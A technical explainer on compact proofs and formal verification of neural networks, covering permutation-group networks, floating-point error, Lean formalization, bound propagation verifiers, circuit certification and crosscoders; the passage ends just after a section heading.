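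A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that $\rho(xy)=\rho(x)\rho(y)$. A simple one uses 5 × 5 matrices that rearrange the entries of a vector. These matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so that direction can be split off, leaving a representation on the remaining four dimensions. This is called the standard representation, and it is irreducible, meaning it can't be split further. The group has seven irreducible representations. Another is the sign, which assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number.

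The trace of $\rho(x)$, the sum of its diagonal entries, is largest when $x$ is the identity. In the standard representation, it equals the number of objects that $x$ leaves in place, minus one. That gives 4 for the identity and at most 2 for any other permutation.

### Two explanations of the same networks

The networks take two permutations $x$ and $y$ and produce a logit for each possible product $z$. Each neuron adds a number that depends on $x$ to a number that depends on $y$, and applies a ReLU. The logit for $z$ is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs plus a bias.

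Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that, for a representation $\rho$, these networks look up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiply them using the ReLU layer, and give each $z$ a logit proportional to the trace of $\rho(xyz^{-1})$. The trace is largest when $z=xy$, because $xyz^{-1}$ is then the identity. In their main network, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits. When they removed the part of the neurons' output that matches $\rho(xy)$ in the standard representation, the loss rose from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

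The evidence is weakest for the matrix multiplication. In the neurons associated with the standard representation, $\rho(xy)$ accounts for only 11.3% of the variance, and most of the rest reflects $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ separately. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how a ReLU layer could multiply in the one-dimensional case, but did not work out how it could multiply larger matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, apart from the one-dimensional sign. They noticed that the numbers a neuron adds take only a few distinct values, which are constant on the cosets of some subgroup. They give an example of a neuron that tests whether $xy$ sends 5 to 1:

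| $k$ | Left input if $x$ sends $k$ to 1 | Right input if $y$ sends 5 to $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If $y$ sends 5 to 2 and $x$ sends 2 to 1, then $xy$ sends 5 to 1, and the inputs −2 and 2 cancel. They cancel only when $xy$ sends 5 to 1, so a positive sum means that it does not, and the neuron's output lowers the logits of all permutations that do. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs further neurons with the signs reversed. With enough neurons for all 25 combinations of start and destination, the correct product is the only permutation whose logit is not lowered.

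The coset account also explains why the logits resemble traces. Two permutations share one of these cosets for each number they send to the same place. For $xy$ and $z$, that count is one more than the trace of $\rho(xyz^{-1})$ in the standard representation. A network that counts shared cosets and one that multiplies matrices would produce the same pattern of logits, so comparing logits with traces can't show which explanation is right.

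### Five vectors and twenty-five neurons

Wu and colleagues found a structure that connects the two accounts. The standard representation acts on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors $b_1,\dots,b_5$, one for each object. The matrix $\rho(x)$ moves $b_k$ to $b_{x(k)}$, so it permutes the five vectors. Other representations permute larger sets of vectors.

In a complete circuit there is a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors from the set $B$, which makes 25 for the standard representation. (Several neurons sometimes share the work of one pair.) All of them use the same additional vector $a$. Up to scale, the circuit adds to the logit of $z$

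$$f(z\mid x,y)=-\sum_{b,b'\in B} b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a-a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b'\big].$$

The table shows the neuron for the pair $b_1,b_5$ when $a$ has inner products 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 with the five vectors. In the formula, the other 24 neurons use the same five values. The coset account describes each neuron on its own and does not require them to share these values.

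A neuron's input weights have the form in the formula exactly when they are built from a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets, as observed earlier. Wu and colleagues' new findings concern how a neuron's output weights depend on its input weights and how the neurons fit together.

This account also explains something Chughtai and colleagues had left open: why networks learn the standard four-dimensional representation much more often than the other four-dimensional one, which is the standard one multiplied by the sign. The smallest set of vectors that this second representation permutes has ten members, so a complete circuit for it takes 100 neurons instead of 25. The six-dimensional representation would need 400 neurons, while Chughtai and colleagues' main network had only 128, and none of the 50 networks they trained for this comparison learned it.

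### Why one input is enough

The formula appears to depend on $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately. To see that it doesn't, write $c=\rho(x^{-1})\,b$ and $c'=\rho(y)\,b'$. The matrices preserve lengths and angles, so $b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a=a^{\top}c$, and the input to the ReLU becomes $a^{\top}(c-c')$. The output weight becomes $c^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,c'$. Since $\rho(x^{-1})$ and $\rho(y)$ only permute the vectors in $B$, summing over all $b$ and $b'$ is the same as summing over all $c$ and $c'$:

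$$f(z\mid x,y)=-\sum_{c,c'\in B} c^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,c'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(c-c')\big].$$

The logit for $z$ therefore depends only on $w=x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $z=xy$. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. For every $x$ and $y$, the network produces the same 120 logits, with only their order changing, and the right answer always gets the same logit. If the network is right on one pair of inputs, it is right on all 14,400 by the same margin.

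For the standard representation, one can work out the logits by hand. Write $a_k$ for the inner product of $a$ and $b_k$. The inner product of $b_i$ and $b_k$ is 4/5 if $i=k$ and −1/5 otherwise, so the sum reduces to

$$f=C-\sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_{w(k)}-a_k\big),$$

where $C$ is the same for every answer. If $w$ is the identity, every term in the sum is zero. Any other $w$ moves at least one $k$ to a larger value, provided the five values are distinct, and this lowers the logit. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the constant $C$ is 8, so the right answer has a logit of 8. The closest wrong answers, for which $w$ swaps two neighboring values, have a logit of 6.

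Trained networks usually combine several such circuits, including a simpler one for the sign. The sum of the circuits still depends only on $w$.

### The verifier's four steps

The verifier takes the network's weights and a string of advice, which states a representation, vectors and a scale for each neuron. It then does the following:

1. It builds an idealized model whose weights follow the formula exactly.
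2. It runs the idealized model on one pair of inputs to find its margin $M$, the difference between the correct logit and the largest wrong one.
3. For each pair $x,y$, it bounds how far the trained network's logits can depart from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this departure, and returns their share of all pairs as the accuracy bound.

Write $\tilde f$ for the idealized model's logits and $f$ for the trained network's. The departure for a pair is at most

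$$L(x,y)=\max_{z}\big|f(z)-\tilde f(z)\big|+\tilde f(xy)-f(xy).$$

The first term limits how much a wrong logit can rise, and the other two give how much the correct logit falls. If $M$ is 2, wrong logits rise by at most 1.2, and the correct logit falls by 0.5, the correct logit still leads by at least 0.3.

The verifier can compute the fall of the correct logit directly, since there is only one per pair. Computing the maximum over all $z$ directly would take as much work as brute force, so the verifier uses an upper bound. Let $h$ be the list of neuron outputs for a pair of inputs and $u_z$ the output weights for $z$, and mark the idealized versions with a tilde. Leaving out the bias, the difference between the two logits is

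$$u_z\cdot h-\tilde u_z\cdot\tilde h=(u_z-\tilde u_z)\cdot h+\tilde u_z\cdot(h-\tilde h)\;\le\;\|u_z-\tilde u_z\|\,\|h\|+\|\tilde u_z\|\,\|h-\tilde h\|.$$

The verifier finds the largest lengths of $u_z-\tilde u_z$ and $\tilde u_z$ once, then needs only two more lengths for each pair. This method ignores any cancellation between neurons, as did the noise bounds for the network that finds the largest of four numbers.

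False advice can't produce a false bound. The verifier checks that the matrices permute the stated vectors, that $a$ is the same for every neuron in a circuit, and that every pair of vectors has equal weight. The single run in the second step is valid only under these conditions. If the advice passes these checks but describes a different network from the one under test, the idealized model may have an excellent margin, but it will be far from the trained network, and few pairs or none will count. Wu and colleagues could therefore use an unreliable clustering program to generate advice several times for each network and keep whichever advice gave the best bound.

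Gross, a co-author, told Filan that the symmetry argument in such a proof explains how to compute the right answer at all, while the bound on the distance explains how this particular network comes to compute it in roughly that way. He called the distance bound "fiddly" and lacking in insight, but said that the same matrix calculations had appeared in the work on the largest of four numbers and on modular addition, so they may carry over to other networks.

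### The bounds for a hundred networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with 128 neurons each, using a training set 40% as large as the full table of pairs. The networks' mean accuracy, measured by brute force, is 100%.

| Verifier | Mean accuracy bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Permuted vectors, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Permuted vectors, the 55% that fit the explanation | 91.7% | |
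| Cosets | 0% | |

Almost none of the networks have a bound close to the average of 50.4%. The bound is near 100% for about half of them and 0% for most of the others. For 45% of the networks it is at least 95%. Multiplying 91.7% by 0.55 gives 50.4%, so the networks that don't fit the explanation add almost nothing to the average.

The verifier is faster than brute force, but by much less than the theory suggests. Brute force computes 120 logits from 128 neurons for each of 14,400 pairs, which takes about 221 million multiplications. The verifier's work grows as the number of neurons times the number of pairs, which is about 1.8 million. The ratio of these two counts is 120, the size of the group, but the measured ratio of running times is 2.9.

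Growth rates leave out constant factors. The verifier goes through the pairs several times, and it also checks the advice and builds the idealized model. A processor can do a few million multiplications in milliseconds, so overhead probably takes up most of the 0.75 seconds. Brute force consists mainly of large matrix multiplications, which software libraries perform very efficiently. The verifier's advantage over brute force should grow with the size of the group.

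The proof is still worthwhile when judged by measured time. Running a network on a third of the inputs would take about 0.75 seconds and prove an accuracy of at most 34%. The proof guarantees a far higher accuracy for the networks that fit the explanation.

Wu and colleagues also tried to turn their accuracy proof into a bound on the networks' loss, which depends on how confident the answers are, but neither of their two methods gave a meaningful result.

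### Accurate networks that the proof can't cover

The networks with poor bounds are about as accurate as the others. Wu and colleagues examined them and found two ways in which many of them depart from the formula.

In some networks the vector $a$ differs between neurons. The change of variables then leaves $x$ and $y$ inside the ReLU, so a single run no longer represents all pairs. These networks tend to have larger weights and a higher loss, so training may have ended in a poor local optimum. Their vectors all lie in a two-dimensional plane, but nobody has yet used this in a proof.

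Other networks lack neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the double sum with fewer terms, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral. This problem is more common when the sets of vectors are large relative to the group. The explanation fails in one way or the other for 78% of the networks trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects, and for 48% of those trained on the 24 permutations of four objects.

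The 91.7% figure therefore applies to networks selected for having the structure the verifier needs. The selection at least uses the networks' weights, not their true errors.

All 100 networks, including those with a bound of 0%, have the two properties observed earlier: their neurons use single representations and are constant on cosets. Someone checking only these properties would have concluded that all the networks work in the same way. Wu and colleagues discovered that they don't when attempts to prove bounds failed for some of them.

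A later theorem covers the part of the structure that all the networks share. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with $x^2$ in place of the ReLU, trained on the complete multiplication table of any finite group. They proved that, with probability one, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, with weights of the form $b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a$ when the representation is real. For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, the theorem describes neurons only individually. It doesn't establish that they share the vector $a$ or that all the pairs are present, the two conditions that fail in the unexplained networks.

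### What a bound of 0% says about the coset account

Wu and colleagues also built a verifier from the coset account. It averages each neuron's weights over the cosets to get an idealized model, and assumes the worst case for anything the account doesn't specify. The account doesn't cover the bias, which is large in practice, so they trained networks without one for this test. The idealized models had positive margins, but these were always smaller than the models' distance from the trained networks, so the bound was still 0%.

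This doesn't show that the coset account is false. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, because turning an informal explanation into a proof is an informal step. They also wrote the proofs for both explanations, and probably put more work into their own. A tight bound doesn't have this problem, since it is valid however much effort went into finding it.

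The failure is plausibly due to gaps in the coset account. It specifies that a neuron's inputs cancel when the product lies in a certain coset, but not how large they are otherwise. A neuron with the values 4, 0.01, 0, −0.01 and −4 would fit the account but hardly respond in many of the cases it is supposed to detect. The account also places few constraints on the output weights. Adding the missing facts, including that all 25 neurons share the same five values, would turn the account into Wu and colleagues' explanation.

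There was no separate verifier for the representation account, which treats the multiplication in the ReLU layer as a black box.

### The same interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues had tested their explanation with causal interventions, changing part of a network and comparing the effect with a prediction. For example, they predicted that replacing the ReLU with the absolute value would lower the loss, because a neuron would then respond whenever its inputs don't cancel. The average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. They considered this strong evidence against the representation account, which gives no reason to expect such an improvement.

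Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from itself and the identity, so there are no useful cosets. Both columns give average accuracy over 128 networks:

| Intervention | Permutations | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right inputs' weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
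| Reverse the sign of the left only | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects go in the same direction for both tasks, so they can't be specific to cosets. According to Wu and colleagues, the linear part of the ReLU cancels across a circuit's neurons, as it does in the integral for modular addition, so replacing the ReLU with $|x|$ roughly doubles the logits. Doubling the logits lowers the loss of any network that is already nearly always right.

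McCracken and colleagues complicate the comparison by arguing that networks for modular addition use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that a neuron responds to similarly but that aren't exact cosets. If so, the two kinds of network may have something in common that the interventions detect, but the interventions would still fail to distinguish exact cosets from approximate ones.

Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions and proofs complement each other. An intervention whose outcome contradicts an explanation is strong evidence against it, but a matching outcome is weak support, because other explanations may predict it too. A proof of a tight bound is strong support for an explanation, but only if the proof is short, and failing to find such a proof is weak evidence against the explanation. Proof length also indicates how simple an explanation is, which interventions don't measure.

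### Compact proofs among methods of evaluation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) open *Evaluating Explanations* with the dispute over permutation networks, as an example of why interpretability needs criteria for choosing between explanations. They list criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy, simplicity, and being hard to vary (not easily adjusted to fit contrary data), and judge how well four methods take these criteria into account.

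Ayonrinde and Jaburi class compact proofs as a method that only evaluates explanations. They class three of the other methods as both producing and evaluating explanations: clustering of a network's inputs or activations, sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into a dictionary of features), and the search for circuits through causal interventions. For a compact proof, the explanation has to come from elsewhere, but any method that describes a network's mechanism step by step can supply it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly because the bound's tightness measures how accurate the explanation is, the proof's length measures how simple the explanation is, and a vague explanation usually yields no useful bound. The ratings are judgments against a written rubric, and Jaburi is also an author of the permutation proof.

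*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms, Ayonrinde and colleagues, 2026) grades explanations by the same two measures, faithfulness and complexity, but does not require a proof. Its framework is based on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures compose.

Researchers still describe the permutation dispute differently. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts, while *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) cites the dispute as a reminder that even experts disagree about what a model has learned. Wu and colleagues call their result a step toward unification and claim to understand only about half of their networks.

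## How much of such a proof a machine has checked

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Gross helps develop one, Coq, but no paper appears to report that Coq or Lean, another widely used one, has accepted a compact proof about a trained network. For all three tasks described so far, ordinary numerical code produced the bounds, and people checked the argument that those bounds are valid.

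### What is on paper and what a computer has run

Gross and colleagues print the argument $Q$ for their strategies and released the code for the verifiers $C$. They include no traces, although by their definition the trace makes up nearly all of a proof. To confirm the bound of 0.953, a reader has to rerun the code and trust PyTorch, the processor, and the researchers' Python translation of the algorithm in $Q$.

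The team calculated the proof lengths by counting the operations its code would need on the real tables, not by measuring written proofs. To get the counts, it ran the code on "phantom tensors", which have the same shapes as the real tables but hold no numbers.

Computing a network's exact accuracy by brute force partly checks the verifier, because a lower bound above that accuracy must be wrong. The check is weak for these networks because they are almost always right, so a faulty verifier that returned 0.95 for every network would pass. Running the verifier on untrained or damaged networks would be a stricter test.

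The 2024 paper gives the effort required as a reason for choosing such a simple task. Any verification project takes a lot of work regardless of its size, and the few large programs that people have verified are nothing like a large transformer.

### Real numbers on paper, rounded numbers in the machine

$Q$ is about real numbers, but the network and the verifier run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. In that arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0.

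Let the subscript $\mathbb R$ mark exact arithmetic and $\mathbb F$ floating-point arithmetic, and let $A$ be the network's accuracy. The argument on paper and the run of the code then establish two separate facts:

$$C_{\mathbb R}(M_{\mathbb R})\le A_{\mathbb R},\qquad C_{\mathbb F}(M_{\mathbb F})=b .$$

To connect them, a complete proof needs two error bounds:

$$\big|C_{\mathbb R}(M_{\mathbb R})-C_{\mathbb F}(M_{\mathbb F})\big|<\varepsilon,\qquad \big|A_{\mathbb R}-A_{\mathbb F}\big|<\varepsilon' .$$

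Together these give $A_{\mathbb F}\ge b-\varepsilon-\varepsilon'$, a statement about the network people actually run. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to supply both bounds, but leave that work to others.

For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, the correction for rounding is probably tiny. Its attention scores span about 440 before the division by $\sqrt{32}$, and neighboring 32-bit numbers of that size differ by at most 0.00003. The correct logit usually leads by several units, so rounding could change the answer on very few lists. A verifier could also require every case to pass by a small safety margin. Someone would still have to prove a bound on the rounding error, which depends on details such as the order in which a processor adds the terms of a long sum.

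Rounding can matter more when a verifier has to certify narrow margins. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 demonstration by Jia and Rinard that numerical error can be exploited to refute robustness claims. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) acknowledge that their verifier's guarantees, like those of other leading verifiers, hold only "modulo floating-point rounding".

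TorchLean is a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks inside Lean. Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are opaque to its kernel, the small program that checks proofs, so George and colleagues wrote a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. They proved that its core operations return the correctly rounded exact result as long as nothing overflows. With such a model, one could state and prove bounds like $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ in Lean.

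The bit-by-bit model is slow. In one experiment, George and colleagues refined a small neural network that controls a physical system, which took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with the model, some 80,000 times as long. At that rate, a verifier that now takes one second would take most of a day.

### What the Lean proofs of 2026 cover

AI systems can now write Lean proofs, which could greatly reduce the work of formalizing $Q$. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an AI agent spent about nine and a half hours studying how many attention heads a transformer needs to represent a given true-or-false function. The agent developed the theory in ordinary mathematical language and used Lean only when a user asked it to. Researchers then edited the Lean code to make it readable and reusable.

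The theorems concern what attention can express when someone can choose the weights freely, so they prove nothing about a trained network. One of them could still be useful for a compact proof. It expresses attention as a ratio of two linear functions (a "linear-fractional" form), and the cubic proof's argument about pure sequences relies on the same kind of ratio.

Manifund's *formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp* is a funding page for a closely related project that planned to build an open Lean library of interpretability theorems between August and November 2026. It argues that long AI-written derivations accumulate subtle errors that human reviewers can't reliably catch but Lean's kernel would reject. The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem expresses the intended claim, so a person still has to compare the formal statement with the network it is supposed to describe.

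*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) contains a Lean proof that replacing a matrix $W$ with an approximation $\hat W$ changes the product $Wx$ by at most the largest singular value of $W-\hat W$ times the length of $x$. Gross and colleagues use this kind of inequality to bound the noise in attention scores. Ladner and Althoff (2026) used AI to formalize the proofs behind their comparison of GPT-2 with its interpretable stand-ins, but a conventional verifier produced the numerical bounds for GPT-2.

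These results are all general lemmas that could become part of a formal $Q$, but nobody appears to have combined them into a theorem about the accuracy of particular trained weights. A fully checked version of the cubic proof would also need a trusted program to replay its 34 million operations.

### How conventional verifiers bound a network

Conventional verifiers are automatic and need no interpretation of the network. The user specifies a region of inputs, such as the neighborhood of one image, and a property that the output should have. The verifier then computes a range guaranteed to contain the output for every input in the region.

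The simplest method is interval propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network, layer by layer. It is fast, but it treats the numbers in a layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU$(x)$ and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, so does each neuron's output. Interval propagation then gives the difference a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1, because it doesn't keep track of the fact that both neurons received the same $x$.

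Linear bound propagation, known as CROWN, keeps some of this information. It bounds each neuron's output above and below by linear functions of the neuron's input, then substitutes these functions backward through the layers until the bounds depend only on the network's input. For $x$ between 0 and 1, ReLU$(x)$ equals $x$, so the difference becomes $x-x=0$ and the bound is exact.

The enclosure loosens when a neuron's input can be either negative or positive. Such a neuron is called unstable. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then

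$$\alpha x\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\;\le\;\tfrac12(x+1)$$

for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The difference between the two neurons is therefore at most $\frac12(x+1)-\alpha x$. With a slope of 0 or 1 this expression reaches 1, which is no better than interval propagation, but with a slope of ½ it is ½ everywhere. The refined method α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent. According to LeCates and Wu, the two best performers in the last two verification competitions both rely on it.

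Case splitting removes the remaining error. The verifier considers negative and positive $x$ separately, and the ReLU is linear in each case.

| Method | Range for $x$ from 0 to 1 | Range for $x$ from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 or 1 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds, slope ½ | 0 | −½ to ½ |
| Linear bounds and one split | 0 | 0 |

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so verifiers split only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

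Gross described the earlier state of the art to Filan as "interval propagation and case analysis". Compact proofs also combine worst-case bounds with case analysis, but a person who has studied the network chooses the cases. The cubic proof, for example, splits into cases by three numbers in the list, whereas a conventional verifier splits by the signs of individual neurons, which usually aren't related to the task in such a simple way.

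### Verifiers that write out their proofs

When a verifier finds an input that violates the property, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on it. A result that no such input exists is harder to check. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that verifiers occasionally contain bugs even when the algorithms behind them are sound. Some verifiers therefore write out a proof that a separate program can check. This proof has much the same role as the trace of $C$ is supposed to have in a compact proof.

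The verifier Marabou writes its proof as a tree that branches at each case split. The tree's size depends heavily on the number of splits and can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Writing proofs also takes a lot of memory and requires switching off some of the verifier's shortcuts.

TorchLean divides the work in a similar way. An outside solver may propose bounds by any method, but they count as proved only after a checker written in Lean has confirmed them against the network's definition. George and colleagues tried 30 queries about small networks that classify handwritten digits. In Lean, interval propagation settled none and linear bounds settled 6. An outside solver using α-CROWN settled 13, but without the Lean check. Even the 6 are not fully formal, because the Lean runs used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel can't reason about.

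To make the proofs shorter, Elboher and colleagues propose verifying a smaller network in place of the original. Suppose one neuron's output is between 0.9 and 1.1, another's is between 1.0 and 1.2, and they feed into a neuron in the next layer with weights 2 and −1. Together they contribute between 2 × 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.6 and 2 × 1.1 − 1.0 = 1.2. Deleting both and letting the next neuron's bias range from 0.6 to 1.2 gives a smaller network whose output range is certain to contain the original network's output.

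The complete proof combines a proof that the smaller network has the property with a proof that its range contains the original's output. If the range is too wide to settle whether the original has the property, the program restores some detail and tries again. The verifier for permutation networks has much the same design, but its idealized model came from an account of the algorithm, whereas this program merges neurons automatically and gives no explanation of how the network works. Elboher and colleagues expect the method to shorten proofs considerably, but they describe it as work in progress and have not yet measured the reduction.

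### Circuits certified over a region of inputs

Verifiers can also test claims about the inside of a network. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly accounts for some behavior. Researchers usually test one by ablating all the other components and running the circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a continuous region and prove one or both of two properties:

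- A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output for every input in small regions around a given set of examples, while the other components have fixed values.
- A circuit is patching-robust if its output on each of the given examples stays within $\delta$ of the full network's when the other components take any values that they could have on some input in a region.

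Patching robustness amounts to pessimal ablation carried out by an automatic verifier. To prove either property, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. The example with two identical neurons is a small version of this setup, so the problem of loose bounds on differences applies directly here.

They also want the circuit to be small, and they distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example network outputs the second of two bits, $x_2$, by combining six components with exclusive-or, in which two equal bits cancel. The first five components are $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1\oplus x_2$ and $x_1\oplus x_2$, and the sixth is always 0.

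| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | the first five components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $x_2, x_1, x_1$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $x_1,\;x_1\oplus x_2$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists | $x_2$ |

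A researcher who deletes components one at a time would not discover that the locally minimal circuit still contains two copies of $x_1$ that one could remove together.

Stronger minimality requires more tests. In a network with $n$ components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of tests proportional to $\log n$, while finding a locally minimal one takes a number that grows as $n^2$. For 1,000 components, that is about ten tests compared with as many as a million. Each test is a call to a verifier, whereas sampling-based circuit discovery runs the circuit on a batch of inputs. In the worst case, the verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

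Hadad and colleagues applied their method to standard vision networks from the verification literature, using the verifier α-β-CROWN. They found that tiny input changes could make circuits from sampling-based methods disagree with the network, while their own circuits came with a certificate for the whole region. The certificate covers only neighborhoods of chosen images. It establishes which components are sufficient there, but not what they compute or how often the network is right.

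Ladner and Althoff bound differences in the same way when they compare a layer of GPT-2 with its stand-in. They also retrained one stand-in with a penalty on the size of the certified range, which reduced the bound by about 90%. This is encouraging for Gross's idea of fine-tuning a network until a proof goes through, although they retrained only the stand-in, not the language model. The retrained stand-in is still a weak basis for interpretation, because only two or three of the 20 strongest features on a sentence provably remain among the strongest when the sentence's words are replaced with synonyms.

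### Certificates from finitely many experiments

A statistical certificate allows a small chance of error in exchange for much less computation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies this approach to circuit discovery. It runs an existing discovery algorithm on random subsamples of the data and certifies that the resulting circuit is stable.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask more generally what a finite number of experiments can establish about how a network computes. An experiment is a series of trials, each of which sets some part of the network to chosen values and records the outcome. A certificate is a rule for asserting a claim, such as "these two attention heads carry the answer", with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ whatever the network's actual mechanism.

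The cost depends on $D^*$, the amount of information per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. He and colleagues prove that any rule certain to confirm a true claim eventually needs at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average. They also give a rule that approaches this minimum as $\alpha$ gets smaller. The experimenter keeps going until the data are $1/\alpha$ times as likely under a fixed mixture of mechanisms as under the best-fitting mechanism that contradicts the claim.

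If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues constructed two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input at a certain delay, so no experiment limited to those inputs and outputs can tell them apart. But recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

The experiments on language models use interchange interventions. The model reads one prompt, and the experimenter overwrites the outputs of selected attention heads with those from another prompt. The trial succeeds if the model gives the other prompt's answer. A set of heads counts as carrying the answer if its success rate exceeds a threshold.

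Suppose the threshold is 90%, the true success rate is 95%, and the experimenter allows a 5% chance of error. The formula gives a minimum of about 180 trials. If the true rate is only 91%, the minimum rises to about 5,200, because it grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold.

He and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. The researchers took the 14 most influential of each model's 144 heads and computed the exact success rate of all 16,384 subsets of those heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which required about 34 million interventions per model. This exhaustive calculation stands in for the brute-force proof.

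All six models are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate, but GPT-2 small needs three heads to carry the answer and each of the others needs two. With a stricter threshold of 95%, even the models that differ only in their seed need different numbers of heads, so accuracy doesn't determine the circuit. The certificates confirmed all 66 claims audited in these models. Across those claims and further tests on a recurrent network, the number of trials was between 3.5 and 19 times the theoretical minimum, so the 95% example above would take roughly 600 to 3,400 trials.

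The method also works on models far larger than any that a compact proof covers. For seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues registered 223 claims in advance and predicted how much work each would take to certify. They certified 220, and the work fell within the predicted range in 89% of cases. They found, for example, that exactly two heads carry a recalled fact in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and exactly three do in a 3-billion-parameter model. These claims identify the heads involved but don't describe the computation inside them, which a compact proof would have to describe at least in part.

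## A small language model described by a crosscoder

For each of the networks above, someone had to study the weights, choose an interpretation and write an argument $Q$ for that one task. An argument about permutations doesn't apply to a different task, and a language model has no single task to study. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) outlines a method that uses one argument for any model and takes the interpretation from a crosscoder, which a computer can train automatically.

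### One dictionary for all layers

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations at one layer using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any given token. Autoencoders trained separately for each layer do not connect the features at one layer to those at the next. Gross told Filan that such a dictionary therefore shows how to divide the data into cases at its own layer, but not what happens before or after that layer.

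Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a version with one list of features for all layers. Let $a^l$ be the network's running vector after layer $l$. The crosscoder reads the vectors at all layers and computes a list $u$ of feature strengths, most of them zero. It then reconstructs every layer from the same list:

$$a^l\;\approx\;W_l\,u .$$

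Column $v$ of the matrix $W_l$ is the direction that represents feature $v$ at layer $l$. This direction can change from layer to layer, and Lindsey and colleagues found that it changes substantially for most features. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping $u$ sparse.

In one hypothetical example, a network carries two features through several layers and combines them into a third. An ideal crosscoder would need three features to describe this, while separate autoencoders would need 13 because they count the same feature again at every layer. Crosscoders take more computation to train, about twice as much for the same loss in tests on an 18-layer model, but this doesn't add to proof length.

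### Reading off the loss

The theorem is now an upper bound on a model's average loss over a fixed dataset, since a lower loss is better.

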